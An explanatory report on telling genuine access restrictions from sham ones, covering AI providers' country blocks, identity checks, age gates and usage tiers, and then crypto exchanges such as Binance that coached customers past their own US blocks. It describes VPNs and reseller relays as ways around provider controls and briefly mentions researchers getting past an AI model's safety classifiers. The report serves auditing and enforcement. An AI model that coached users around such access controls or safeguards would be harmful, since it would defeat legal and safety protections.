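# How to tell whether an AI provider's access restrictions are genuine or a sham

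## What access restrictions do, and why a leak does not prove bad faith

An access restriction is a rule, together with the means of enforcing it, that limits who may use a service or which of its functions they may use. Companies that run large AI models apply several at once. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both turn away users in certain countries, ask some customers to prove who they are, treat minors differently from adults, and reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for people they have vetted. All of these restrictions leak, meaning that some people they should exclude get in.

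An access restriction is a sham when the provider presents it as real but intends or knowingly allows it to fail. Regulators and auditors trying to identify sham restrictions usually see a leak first, but a leak is poor evidence on its own because genuine restrictions also let some unauthorized people through.

### Addresses, VPNs, APIs and relays

Every device on the internet connects from an IP address, a number that lets other computers send replies back to it. Network companies hold these numbers in batches, which commercial databases match to countries, so a provider can guess a user's location from the address. The guess may be wrong if, for example, the user has a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another computer and makes the user appear to be at that computer's location. Many people use VPNs for ordinary reasons, such as an employer's security policy, and a provider that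 refused all VPN traffic would block them too.

People use a model through a chat window or through an API, which lets software send requests to the model. Businesses that buy API access often build products for their own customers, with whom the provider has no direct contact. A relay exploits this arrangement. It is a reseller's server that pools AI accounts and forwards users' requests, so the provider sees the relay instead of the user. A VPN disguises only the user's location, but a relay replaces the user's account, payment card and identity documents with the reseller's, and a provider that checks these may find nothing wrong.

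### The four kinds of restriction

A country block refuses users whom the provider judges to be in, or controlled from, a listed country. OpenAI instead lists the places where it supports its API and treats everywhere else as unsupported. The provider checks where the connection and payment method come from, and may respond with an error message. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that accounts can also be blocked or suspended, including those of people who offer access to others in unsupported places, which would cover a relay. Some blocks also depend on the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls a customer, as in Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025).

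An identity check, known in finance as know-your-customer (KYC), verifies who a customer is. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business submits its legal name, address and official documents, with a tax or registration number if OpenAI requests one, and OpenAI may compare these with government records and screen the applicant for risk. An individual presents a physical government identity document, sometimes with a selfie, and may verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI then approves the business, declines it or asks for more information. A rejected applicant keeps whatever access it already had, so the check restricts only particular products and models. It should stop people with a reason to hide their names, such as fraudsters and users the provider has already banned. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes much the same procedure, except that someone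 who has used up the permitted attempts can ask staff to review the case, while OpenAI rules out manual overrides.

An age gate depends on a user's declared, estimated or documented age. ChatGPT uses an estimate, which may draw on the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. If the system predicts that a user is under 18, they keep their account but get a version with less sexual and violent content and some limits on features. An adult misjudged as a minor can verify their age by submitting a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. Anthropic does not allow minors as users.

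A usage tier is a level of access (volume, features or capability) that a provider gives only to customers who meet a condition. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets the monthly spending cap for API customers at $500 on the Start tier, $1,000 on Build and $200,000 on Scale. Anthropic places customers automatically, based on their usage history and account standing, and may start new customers on even lower limits to guard against fraud and abuse. The cap keeps unknown customers from operating on a large scale. OpenAI's Daybreak is a different sort of tier, for cybersecurity work. Its Blue level reduces refusals on some general models for vetted defenders, and its Red level, normally available only to approved organisations, adds specialised hacking models. OpenAI considers identity, risk and intended use, tells applicants that a purchase alone does not guarantee access, and forbids approved customers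 to resell it. Individual applicants must be adults and pass an identity check, so someone who passes it with a false document may also gain some of the tier's access.

### Leak rate and false blocks

A restriction's leak rate is the share of attempts by excluded people that get through. A false block is the refusal of someone who is entitled to access. Unless an operator learns more about its users, it can usually lower the leak rate only by causing more false blocks, and vice versa.

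In an invented example, 10,000 people each try once to open an account with a provider. Of these, 1,000 are in a country the provider excludes and 9,000 are entitled to an account. Software scores each applicant from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be in the excluded country, and the provider refuses everyone above a cut-off.

| Rule | Excluded people admitted | Leak rate | Entitled people refused | Share of entitled people refused |
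|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse scores above 80 | 400 | 40% | 90 | 1% |
| Refuse scores above 50 | 100 | 10% | 900 | 10% |
| Refuse scores above 80, with the payment card's country added to the score | 200 | 20% | 90 | 1% |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 50 stops another 300 excluded people but also turns away another 810 who were entitled to an account. Half of the 1,800 people the provider now refuses are entitled customers. A provider that declines to go that far may be weighing the loss of those customers in good faith. In the last row, the provider halves its leaks without increasing false blocks, because it uses additional information instead of a stricter cut-off. If it already held the card data and never looked at them, the claim that a tighter control would hurt customers is a weak defence.

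Providers openly accept that stricter safeguards will also block some legitimate use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests, around Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. Anthropic set them to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, with a much wider margin than for any earlier model. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted routine coding and debugging more often. These classifiers sort requests rather than people, but controls that sort people involve the same trade-off. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* says that when the company is not confident that a user is an adult, it applies the under-18 version by default. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature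 is misfiring* reported that some adults were put in teen mode as a result. Complaints from wrongly restricted users are weak evidence that a provider is making an effort, since a badly built control will also refuse people, and often the wrong ones.

A provider cannot work out its leak rate from its sign-up figures, because an excluded person who gets through looks like any other customer. If it catches few evaders, it may have few of them or may be bad at detecting them.

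### Three explanations of a leak

Some leaks come from people who put more effort into getting in than a reasonable control could withstand. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, seven attempts give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52), and 22 attempts give about 90%. Leak rates also depend on motive. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) argues that minors may have less reason to get around an age check that only switches on safer settings than one that shuts them out entirely, provided the settings do not spoil the service for them. If that is right, two providers could install identical age gates and record different leak rates because one withholds more than the other.

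The second explanation is neglect. The operator does not want the control to fail, but does not maintain it, fund it or look at its results. The last explanation is design, where the operator creates the gap deliberately, or finds it and leaves it open, usually because the excluded customers bring in money. The standard example is the crypto exchange Binance, which pleaded guilty to US charges in 2023.

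Three providers' country blocks could have the same leak rate for different reasons. Suppose each lets through 200 of every 1,000 attempts. At the first provider, the 200 come through relays whose accounts pass every check, and staff close the relays they find while new ones open. The second bought a database of IP addresses years ago and never renewed it, so the 200 come from addresses that the database assigns to the wrong country. The third blocks nearly everyone, but its sales team may exempt any account that spends enough, and the 200 come from exempt accounts. Traffic figures would show a 20% leak rate for all three. Outside testers posing as small customers would rate the third provider best, because none of them would spend enough to qualify for an exemption.

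The evidence that separates these providers is inside the company. An auditor has to find out what the operator knew from its alerts, support tickets and the reports that reached managers. The auditor then asks what the operator could have done at little expense, such as renewing a database. Hunting relays, by contrast, is expensive and never ends. The auditor also looks closely at exemptions, although some are proper. The US Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), issues licences for dealings that its rules otherwise prohibit, so serving a customer who holds one is not a leak. Finally, the auditor checks whether the operator described its control accurately to others, for example by admitting to a regulator that some excluded users get through. A provider that claims to block them all while keeping a list of exempt accounts has described its control inaccurately.

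The reason for a leak can also change while the leak stays the same. If outsiders find a way around a restriction in January, the leak starts as evasion. If a customer reports it in March and nobody has acted by the summer, it has become neglect. If a manager then works out what the prohibited accounts are worth and tells staff not to block them, the leak is by design.

### Legal duties and a provider's own promises

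Good faith is an honest attempt to make a restriction work, and an operator shows it by how it acts on what it knows. An auditor can judge that attempt only against a specific duty or promise. Some restrictions come from the law and others from the provider's own terms, and this difference can arise overnight.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that no export controls had applied to the models before then. A German customer's use of Fable 5 on 11 June was therefore allowed, though the same use two days later would have been a breach. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the unpublished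 order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. This prevented leaks to foreign nationals but also blocked every American customer, although the order did not apply to them.

An identity check would not have saved Fable 5. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that driving licences in most US states do not record citizenship, and that foreigners on visas can obtain them. A check designed to establish a name or age may be sound and still be useless for a duty that depends on nationality. An auditor who faults the check for that is applying the wrong standard.

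Anthropic itself requires users to be at least 18. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that new laws in certain US states require app stores to verify ages and pass the result to developers, and that Anthropic uses this information to enforce its rule. The rule is no stricter than before, but the company now knows more about users' ages. Ignoring an app store's signal would be harder to excuse than failing to guess a teenager's age without one.

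Breaking a legal duty does not by itself show bad faith either. OFAC can impose civil penalties on a company that neither knew of a violation nor had reason to know of it, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*. For a voluntary promise, the main question is whether the provider described its practice truthfully. The provider may relax its own rule and announce the change, which it cannot do with a sanctions law.

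### Words for degrees of fault

Lawyers distinguish several states of mind between honest failure and a sham. Suppose a provider's login records show a customer working from an excluded country. If nobody has read the records, but a careful operator would have read them and seen the breach, the provider has reason to know of it. If a manager reads them, recognises a serious risk of a breach and keeps serving the customer, that is reckless disregard. If a manager instead believes a breach is likely and tells staff not to open the records, so that nobody can confirm it, that is wilful blindness.

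The leading American example of wilful blindness is *Global-Tech Appliances*, a 2011 U.S. Supreme Court decision about deep fryers. A manufacturer called Pentalpha had copied a competitor's fryer from a model sold overseas, knowing that it would carry no US patent markings. Pentalpha did not tell the lawyer who evaluated its product that it was a copy. The Court held that a jury could find wilful blindness on these facts. In a passage quoted in 271 Patent Blog's *SCOTUS* (2011), it ranked wilful blindness above recklessness, where a person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and above negligence, where a person should have known of the risk but did not.

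Definitions of recklessness and knowledge differ between bodies of law. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's false-claims ruling in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), reckless disregard requires that the defendant was conscious of the risk. OFAC's enforcement guidelines, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), also treat a failure to take even minimal care as reckless. Under those guidelines, a company has reason to know what it should have learned through reasonable diligence. US export rules, as quoted by NYU Compliance & Enforcement, instead list "reason to know" as a variant of knowledge, which they define to include awareness of a high probability.

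Under its guidelines, OFAC also asks whether a company that did not know of a violation had arranged its business so as not to know, or had legitimate reasons for an arrangement that happened to keep it from knowing. This question suits AI providers well. Persona, which checks ages for OpenAI, does not pass on users' selfies or identity documents and deletes them within seven days. That protects users' privacy but also prevents OpenAI from going back to examine a doubtful document. Anthropic also leaves identity documents with Persona, but can consult the records when it reviews an appeal. Either arrangement may be in good faith, and an auditor would need to see why the company chose it.

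## How crypto exchanges kept up blocks while helping customers past them

A crypto exchange is an online market for bitcoin and other digital currencies. Several of the largest set up offshore and announced that Americans could not trade there. They did this because the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, requires an exchange that does substantial business in the United States to run identity checks and report suspicious transactions, even if its offices are abroad. An exchange with no American customers could avoid these duties. But Americans were some of the best customers. Binance, BitMEX, KuCoin and OKX served them anyway, and all four pleaded guilty to US crimes between 2023 and 2025.

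Prosecutors charged the companies with operating unregistered or without anti-money-laundering controls, and no criminal count was for running a false country block itself. The blocks matter as evidence of what each company knew and wanted, and Binance left the most detailed record.

### What Binance admitted

The fullest account is the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act. Binance admitted only the facts in the order that also appear in its criminal plea agreement, which covers August 2017 to October 2022, and neither admitted nor denied the rest. It settled on similar terms with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. The CFTC's *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023)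 sets out a federal court's findings.

According to prosecutors' summary of the court documents, the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023), Binance promised in 2019 to block US customers but then took steps to keep many of them, especially its "VIPs", who traded most. Executives including Changpeng Zhao, the founder and chief executive, planned to help VIPs register new accounts under offshore companies. Employees phoned American VIPs and encouraged them to supply information suggesting they were outside the US. As part of its plea, Binance agreed that the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* were "true and accurate". It also admitted collecting about $1.61 billion in fees on transactions involving US users, according to the department's *Government's Memorandum Regarding Plea Proceedings* (2023).

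The regulators' orders add dates, customers and chat messages. Their findings that go beyond the plea are official, but Binance has not conceded them. Binance did admit to FinCEN that it acted wilfully, but only in the civil sense, which requires only reckless disregard or wilful blindness.

### Binance's block, step by step

For about two years after it launched in July 2017, Binance did nothing to keep Americans out. Customers could open an account with only an email address and withdraw just under two bitcoin a day, at times worth more than $130,000. FinCEN found that, by Binance's own calculations, US users who had never passed an identity check outnumbered those who had by four to one.

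In June 2019 Binance changed its terms of use to exclude US persons and announced a separate, registered exchange for them called Binance.US. In September it claimed to have begun blocking customers by IP address, but according to the CFTC order it had instead added a pop-up window. A visitor with a US IP address could click a button to certify that they were not a US person, then trade as before. Until January 2021, Binance accepted this certification even from customers whom its own records showed to be American. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* dates the first IP blocking of US users to April 2021.

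In August 2019, Binance wrote to a state regulator that oversaw one of its partner companies. It said that it blocked users it determined to be in the United States, and that a manual check during identity verification would catch Americans who used a VPN. FinCEN found that this manual check did not exist and that the vast majority of users did not have to verify their identity.

According to the CFTC order, monthly revenue reports prepared for Zhao put the US share of customers at about 19.9% in January 2020 and 17.8% in June. Some Americans may have left because of the new terms, but evidently most stayed, and Zhao had reason to know this.

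Binance stood to lose a lot of money if it blocked Americans. CoinDesk's *Binance Got Huge Due to U.S. Customers. That Was Illegal, U.S. Says* (2023) reported that they brought in the bulk of its early revenue. Official figures for later dates are lower but still large. American VIPs at times accounted for roughly 15 to 20% of transaction fees, and one of them made up 12% of trading volume in October 2020. VIPs of all nationalities produced between two-thirds and three-quarters of trading volume and revenue in 2019, according to internal reports that FinCEN reviewed. The American VIPs' constant trading also made it easier for other customers to trade, so losing them would have cost Binance more than their own fees.

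Senior managers met in the summer of 2019, before the pop-up appeared, to plan how to keep these customers. They started with the 22 most active American VIPs. According to FinCEN, Zhao said the aim was to reduce Binance's losses while keeping US regulators from troubling it. If a VIP had already submitted American documents, staff were to ask privately for new ones from an offshore company. If Binance knew only that the VIP's IP address was American, staff were to suggest changing it, in practice by using a VPN. A senior manager noted that the work would leave no "work order record". Some employees gave customers false names because they feared the process would leak.

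By October 2020, the practice had become a written policy called "VIP Handling", according to the CFTC order. Staff transferred a customer's fee level, withdrawal limits and bonuses to the new account, so only the account holder's name changed. In December, a VIP team member wrote that Binance would not restrict its top 100 users even after emailing them about the restrictions. The crypto critic Molly White recounts that Samuel Lim, the chief compliance officer, had already described Binance's compliance in a chat as "email sending and no action".

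One example is a company that FinCEN calls only "Customer A", which belonged to a well-known US trading firm. When it opened a Binance account in January 2018, it gave its country as the USA and attached an employee's US passport and a chart naming its American majority beneficial owner. Zhao received these papers by email. In October 2020 an employee asked Lim to exempt the customer from rules about US links and owners' passports. Lim replied that a recent US case against BitMEX had made management more cautious, and asked whether the business team still wanted to go ahead. The exemption was approved the same day. In late 2021 Binance moved the customer's fee tier and other terms to a new company in the British Virgin Islands, which also had American owners. Binance removed the customer only as part of its settlement with FinCEN.

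Binance also relabelled its US users in internal reports. More than a year after it announced the block, a monthly report listed 16% of registered users under the United States, more than under any other country. The next report had no US label, and about 17% of users appeared as "UNKWN" (unknown), according to *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks Announcing Binance and CEO Guilty Pleas*. FinCEN found that a senior manager had told the employee in charge of the database to make the change and to limit who could see information about these users. The court in the CFTC case found that Zhao had directed the relabelling.

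Americans could also trade through brokers. Binance let companies it called Exchange Brokers open unlimited sub-accounts for their own clients, who did not have to register with Binance, so the brokers worked much like relays. Customer E, a company tied to a US trading firm, changed its registration with Binance three times, then moved to a broker's sub-account to get around stricter identity checks. Binance had roughly 100 brokers in November 2022. FinCEN used public information to examine about half of them. It identified 6 as US firms, found clear signs that 16 served US users, and found 22 that appeared to place no restrictions on Americans.

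In 2022 Binance changed its definition of an American company. Its earlier test looked mainly at beneficial owners and would have forced it to remove commercially important VIPs. An exchange can have good reasons to revise such a test, because a customer's place of incorporation, owners and traders may all be in different countries. But FinCEN found that Binance never fully applied the new test either, and kept VIPs with clear US ties. Prosecutors later gave KuCoin less freedom to adjust its definition, because the *U.S. v. KuCoin Plea Agreement and Attachments* (2025) itself defines a "U.S. User", based in part on documents that customers provide in identity checks.

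The evidence about Binance.US is less clear. In late 2018 senior managers received two presentations proposing a US company that would attract regulators' attention and shield the main exchange. The managers rejected the approach in a message to the presentations' author. FinCEN nevertheless concluded from Binance's later actions that it had set up Binance.US partly as a decoy. Lim later wrote to the finance chief that regulators could use the US company to reach Binance for its past conduct, and the finance chief answered that this had been one of its purposes. That answer supports FinCEN's conclusion, but the managers' earlier rejection is evidence against it.

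### BitMEX, OKX and KuCoin

BitMEX, which sold contracts based on the price of bitcoin, announced in 2015 that it was leaving the US market. Its founders Arthur Hayes and Benjamin Delo knew that the withdrawal "was a sham", according to the US Department of Justice's *Founders Of Cryptocurrency Exchange Plead Guilty To Bank Secrecy Act Violations*. Delo let a customer who was openly based in the United States keep trading because the customer was "famous in Bitcoin". He then changed the customer's country in BitMEX's records to one he knew was false.

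The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Information* (2024), the document charging BitMEX, alleges that the company checked each customer's IP address only once, so a customer who passed from a foreign address could later trade from an American one. BitMEX also had a rule that blocked addresses in certain restricted countries, but until at least September 2018 it exempted US addresses and no others. The one-time check might be poor engineering, but exempting the one country BitMEX claimed to have left is much harder to explain as carelessness. BitMEX pleaded guilty to the charge in July 2024, though a guilty plea does not by itself confirm every detail in a charging document.

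OKX had an official policy against American customers from 2017. It later blocked US IP addresses from trading or depositing, but knew that customers could get around the block with cheap VPNs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *OKX Pleads Guilty To Violating U.S. Anti-Money Laundering Laws*. Every operator of an IP block knows that VPNs exist, so that knowledge alone is weak evidence of bad faith. But OKX also let retail customers open accounts and trade without an identity check until about November 2022, so someone with a VPN faced no second barrier.

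When OKX began asking all customers for information, it did not at first verify their answers. In April 2023 an employee told a potential customer in the United States to give a false nationality and a made-up identity number. Until early 2024 OKX also accepted trades from "non-disclosure brokers", which did not tell it who their clients were. US customers traded more than $1 trillion on the platform. The U.S. Department of Justice attributes these facts to "court documents and admissions", so OKX has conceded at least some of them.

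KuCoin required no identifying information from customers until at least July 2023. Its employees said on social media that identity checks were not mandatory, sometimes in reply to people who had said they were in the United States. It served about 1.5 million registered US users, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Kucoin Pleads Guilty To Unlicensed Money Transmission Charge*. In August 2023 KuCoin introduced mandatory checks, but not for existing customers who only wanted to withdraw money or close positions. Unlike Binance, KuCoin was not pretending to enforce a check, since its employees openly told customers it was optional, so its plea is better evidence of a missing control than of a false one.

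### Penalties, replies and pardons

| Exchange | Company's guilty plea | Fees from US users | Forfeiture | Criminal fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | November 2023 | $1.61 billion | $2.51 billion | $1.81 billion | $4.32 billion |
| BitMEX | July 2024 | Not stated | None announced | $100 million | $100 million |
| KuCoin | January 2025 | At least $184.5 million | $184.5 million | $112.9 million | $297.4 million |
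| OKX | February 2025 | Hundreds of millions, including profits | $420.3 million | $84.4 million | $504.7 million |

Binance's forfeiture covers its fees from US users and $899 million for trades it caused between Americans and people in Iran. FinCEN's $3.4 billion penalty and the CFTC's $2.7 billion in penalties and repaid gains largely overlap with the criminal total, so adding the three would count some money more than once. Zhao resigned, and Lim agreed to pay $1.5 million, according to the CFTC's *Binance Former Chief Compliance Officer, Samuel Lim, Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million* (2023).

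KuCoin paid penalties of about 1.6 times the fees it had earned from Americans. Even if it had known that amount in advance, serving them would have been profitable on average if the chance of punishment was below about 62% (184.5 ÷ 297.4). This estimate ignores running costs, lost business and the founders' own penalties, but it shows why fear of a fine may not be enough to make a company enforce its block.

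Repairs made after an investigation begins may be genuine, but they are weak evidence that a company acted in good faith in the years before it. In the CFTC case, Binance and Zhao told the court that Binance had introduced comprehensive controls to identify Americans, including a checklist for determining the nationality of companies. FinCEN acknowledged the improvements but gave them less weight because the most significant ones came only after investigations had begun. OKX received a 25% reduction from the bottom of its recommended fine range for cooperating and fixing problems promptly.

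Prosecutors described BitMEX's controls as "toothless or easily overridden" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Global Cryptocurrency Exchange BitMEX Fined $100 Million For Violating Bank Secrecy Act*, which announced the company's sentence in January 2025. The company had separately paid $100 million in 2021 to settle civil cases, COIN360 reported. Its founders had each paid a $10 million criminal fine, and one of them, Hayes, also received six months of house arrest, according to ForkLog.

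Two months later President Donald Trump pardoned the three founders, according to Reuters' *Trump pardons BitMEX co-founders, White House official says*. BitMEX told Reuters that the pardons also covered a former employee and the company that ran the exchange. CryptoSlate's *Trump exonerates BitMEX co-founder in landmark anti-money laundering case* reported that Delo called the pardons a "vindication" and blamed an outdated law and politicised enforcement. His objection to the prosecution leaves open whether he falsified the famous customer's country. Trump also pardoned Zhao in October 2025, though Binance's own plea was a separate case. A pardon forgives an offence without deciding whether the underlying facts are true, so the records remain as useful as evidence as they were before.

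### Recurring signs and their innocent explanations

Six signs recur across these cases, though an honest company could show any of them: exemptions for customers who bring in more revenue, coaching on how to get past the blocks, altered records, information the company had but didn't use, unchecked intermediaries and false assurances.

A company may have a fair reason to exempt a large customer temporarily. A trading firm with big open positions might need months to leave without heavy losses, and an American group might own a foreign business that really trades from abroad. A company acting for these reasons would set an end date and find out who ran the foreign business. Binance instead gave Customer A several extensions because it was "a big client", and Lim let the business team decide whether to seek an exemption. BitMEX had no such reason for favouring its famous customer.

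One salesperson who wants a commission might coach customers past a block. That could explain the two OKX messages that prosecutors quoted, since both came from the same employee, but prosecutors said employees had given such advice on several occasions. At Binance, the help came with a script, a written policy and the chief executive's support. One employee even told a broker's lawyer how to complete an identity form despite its block on the United States as a passport country. Binance's public guide to VPNs is much weaker evidence because, although it hinted that a VPN could unlock restricted sites, such guides also have ordinary uses.

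A company might limit access to customer data to protect privacy. Relabelling users as "unknown" could also be an honest correction, since IP addresses can mislead, but an honest correction would apply the same standard to every country. Binance's manager gave an instruction about the US code, and nearly the same share of users then appeared as "unknown". An auditor could check whether users identified by IP address in other countries were also relabelled. Delo's change to BitMEX's records needs no such check, because prosecutors say he knew the new country was false.

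Large companies collect more information than anyone reads, and a single American login may belong to a traveller. Neglect could explain why nobody restricted one American trading firm's account after Binance's software logged signs that the firm was using a VPN. It does not explain the inaction on the monthly reports, which were prepared for Zhao. BitMEX also had internal records in September 2018 showing that thousands of accounts with US location information could still trade.

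A company can avoid uncomfortable information by choosing what to examine. FinCEN found that Binance's first outside review of its anti-money-laundering controls, in March 2020, covered 31 accounts and excluded every customer who had not passed an identity check. Binance may have kept the review small to save money, but excluding those customers meant the review could not detect the main gap in the controls, which Binance already knew about.

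Unchecked intermediaries have the best innocent explanation. Financial companies often rely on brokers to check their own clients, and some of the brokers on Binance had affiliates registered with US regulators. Relying on a broker is reasonable if the exchange finds out what the broker checks. Until the end of 2021, Binance did not require its Exchange Brokers to confirm that they checked their clients at all, and it did not evaluate the checks itself until 2022. It then removed many of the brokers it examined, so it could have found out earlier what they were checking. OKX's non-disclosure brokers kept their clients' identities from the exchange by design. Clients may have had a commercial reason for this, such as hiding their trading strategies, but OKX could not claim to know that none of them was American.

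People sometimes believe the false assurances they give. The employee who answers a regulator's letter may rely on engineers, and a word like "block" can be ambiguous. Binance might have argued that it did block anyone who failed to certify that they were not American. It could not defend its account of the manual check for VPN users in the same way, because no such check existed. The letter's author may still have been misled, so an investigator would need to trace who supplied the claim. BitMEX's executives also made false statements to a bank, allegedly hiding that an account was for the exchange's business. That shows a willingness to deceive, but it is only indirect evidence about the country block.

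### What prosecuted cases leave out

We know these cases in detail because investigators obtained internal records and prosecutors won guilty pleas, so they are not a fair sample of exchanges with leaky blocks. Much of the evidence against Binance is in messages that its managers had tried not to create. Zhao told a colleague to warn an American trading firm not to connect from a US address, and added "Don't leave anything in writing." The CFTC order states that staff, on Zhao's instructions, discussed US customers in apps that deleted messages automatically. A more careful company could have run the same scheme and left only a leaky block and some oddly large exemptions as evidence, which an auditor would miss by waiting for a written admission.

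Honest companies are also missing from these cases, because regulators have little reason to publish a long account of an exchange that gave a big customer extra time, explained why and then closed the account. The cases therefore show how often a sign appears in proven schemes, but not how often it appears elsewhere. Suppose 10 of 100 exchanges run sham restrictions. Nine of those 10 let a large customer stay past a deadline, and so do 30 of the 90 honest exchanges. Only 9 of the 39 exchanges that grant such an exemption, or 23%, are then running a sham.

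The public accounts are also selective, because prosecutors and regulators chose which messages to quote, and no trial tested them. Binance and Zhao agreed not to contradict the facts in their pleas, so their later silence does not show that they accept every interpretation of those facts. Binance's written policy and the instruction to relabel American users are stronger evidence than a single chat remark, because they changed what staff did and can be checked against user accounts and databases.

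## How sanctions enforcers grade a failed control

The exchanges that pleaded guilty were extreme cases. OFAC also handles country blocks that failed for more ordinary reasons. Its published settlements cover companies whose working controls had a gap as well as companies with no controls, and they show how one regulator sets financial penalties according to the degree of fault.

OFAC can penalise even a company that had no reason to know of a violation, so the company's state of mind matters mainly when OFAC chooses its response. OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009) allow it to take no action, send a cautionary letter, issue a formal finding of violation without a fine, impose a civil penalty or refer the case for criminal investigation. It weighs ten named factors, including wilfulness, managers' awareness, the harm done, the compliance programme and any steps the company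 took to fix the problem, and it can consider others if the case calls for them.

### The penalty grid

If OFAC decides to fine a company, it first sets a base penalty for each violation. The amount depends on whether the violation was egregious and whether the company reported it voluntarily.

| | Company reported it | Company did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the transaction's value, up to $188,850 | A "schedule amount" that rises with the transaction's value, up to $377,700 |
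| Egregious | Half the legal maximum | The legal maximum |

Under the law behind most sanctions programmes, the maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. The dollar figure comes from OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025). It still applies in 2026 because a lapse in government funding left officials without the price data for a new adjustment, according to *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a memo from the White House budget office (OMB).

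OFAC finds the schedule amount by rounding up the transaction's value, to $1,000 if it is below $1,000, to $10,000 if it is between $1,000 and $10,000, and in wider steps above that. On small transactions, self-reporting can reduce the penalty by much more than the usually cited 50%, the figure given in Orrick's *OFAC launches voluntary self-disclosure portal for potential sanctions violations* (2026). A non-egregious sale of $2,000 has a base penalty of $1,000 if the company reports it and $10,000 if it does not.

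OFAC's director or deputy director decides whether a violation is egregious, meaning particularly serious. They give most weight to whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly and to what it knew. They also consider the harm done and the company's circumstances, such as its size and experience. The quality of the compliance programme is not one of these factors, though OFAC can consider it later, when it raises or lowers the base penalty.

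To qualify for the lower penalties, a company must normally report the violation before, or at the same time as, any government agency discovers it. Senior management must have authorised the report, which must also be accurate and complete. Several organisations that commented on the draft guidelines wanted OFAC to consider the reporting company's good faith instead. OFAC refused because it "would be unable to ascertain the good or bad faith" of such companies, and preferred to ask whether it would have learned of the violation anyway. Its admission that it could not judge good faith is notable because it can subpoena records. However, it still has to judge wilfulness when it decides whether a violation is egregious.

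OFAC publishes ranges for two discounts. A company that cooperates substantially but did not report itself generally gets 25 to 40% off the base penalty, and a company with a first violation gets up to 25% off. OFAC has declined to publish a range for repairs because they vary too much.

### Exodus: the same advice at two prices

Exodus, a Nebraska company, makes a free software wallet for holding and sending digital currency. It earned fees when customers traded through partner exchanges inside the wallet, but did not process the trades itself. Its terms of use banned people in embargoed countries from using the wallet, but for much of the period at issue Exodus had no practical way to enforce the ban, and it did not train its staff on it. OFAC (2025) found 254 occasions between October 2017 and January 2019 when Exodus's support staff helped users who had said they were in Iran.

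In the spring of 2018 one partner exchange began blocking Iranian IP addresses, and Iranian users wrote to Exodus asking why they could no longer trade. On 16 May Exodus's chief executive replied to an inquiry that the exchange was probably complying with US sanctions. Managers and support staff understood this too. On 12 occasions, staff told a user in Iran that such a block was due to US sanctions or US law, then recommended a VPN anyway. One employee wrote that the new restriction had shocked many people at Exodus, and mentioned Iranian customers who had got around it.

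OFAC judged those 12 occasions egregious and the other 242 not. The base penalty was therefore:

- 12 × $377,700 = $4,532,400
- 242 × $1,000 = $242,000
- Total: $4,774,400

Exodus settled for $3,103,360, exactly 65% of the base penalty. OFAC credited its cooperation, its clean record, its small size at the time and the millions of dollars it had since spent on compliance, but did not say how much each was worth. The 12 egregious violations were less than 5% of the total number but accounted for 95% of the base penalty. If OFAC had classed them as non-egregious, the settlement would have been $165,100 at the same 65%.

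The 12 cases were egregious because the employee had acknowledged the legal reason for the block and then helped the customer past it, much as an OKX employee coached a customer through an identity check. Staff generally knew the customer's location in all 254 cases, and OFAC found recklessness in all of them, so neither was enough to make a case egregious. Recommending a VPN was not enough either, since Exodus gave that advice to users everywhere for privacy and security, and to Iranians partly because their own government restricted the internet.

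The block belonged to another company. DLA Piper's *OFAC sanctions enforcement in fintech and crypto* (2026) notes that a company may be liable for causing someone else's violation, as may have happened here. OFAC also criticised Exodus's management, which recognised that sanctions applied to the exchange but did not consider whether they applied to Exodus too. Exodus did not consult outside lawyers about its obligations until December 2018, seven months after the chief executive's message.

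Swedbank Latvia fared better than Exodus after sending payments around another bank's block. According to Dechert's *When You Got It, Flaunt It* (2023), a US bank rejected payments from a Swedbank Latvia customer because they came from Crimea, which was under US sanctions. The customer falsely assured Swedbank Latvia that Crimea was not involved, and an employee sent the payments through a different US bank. OFAC treated all 386 violations as non-egregious, though it held that Swedbank Latvia had reason to know the truth from the customer's file and IP address. The difference seems to be that the employee relied on a lie, whereas Exodus's customers had been honest about where they were.

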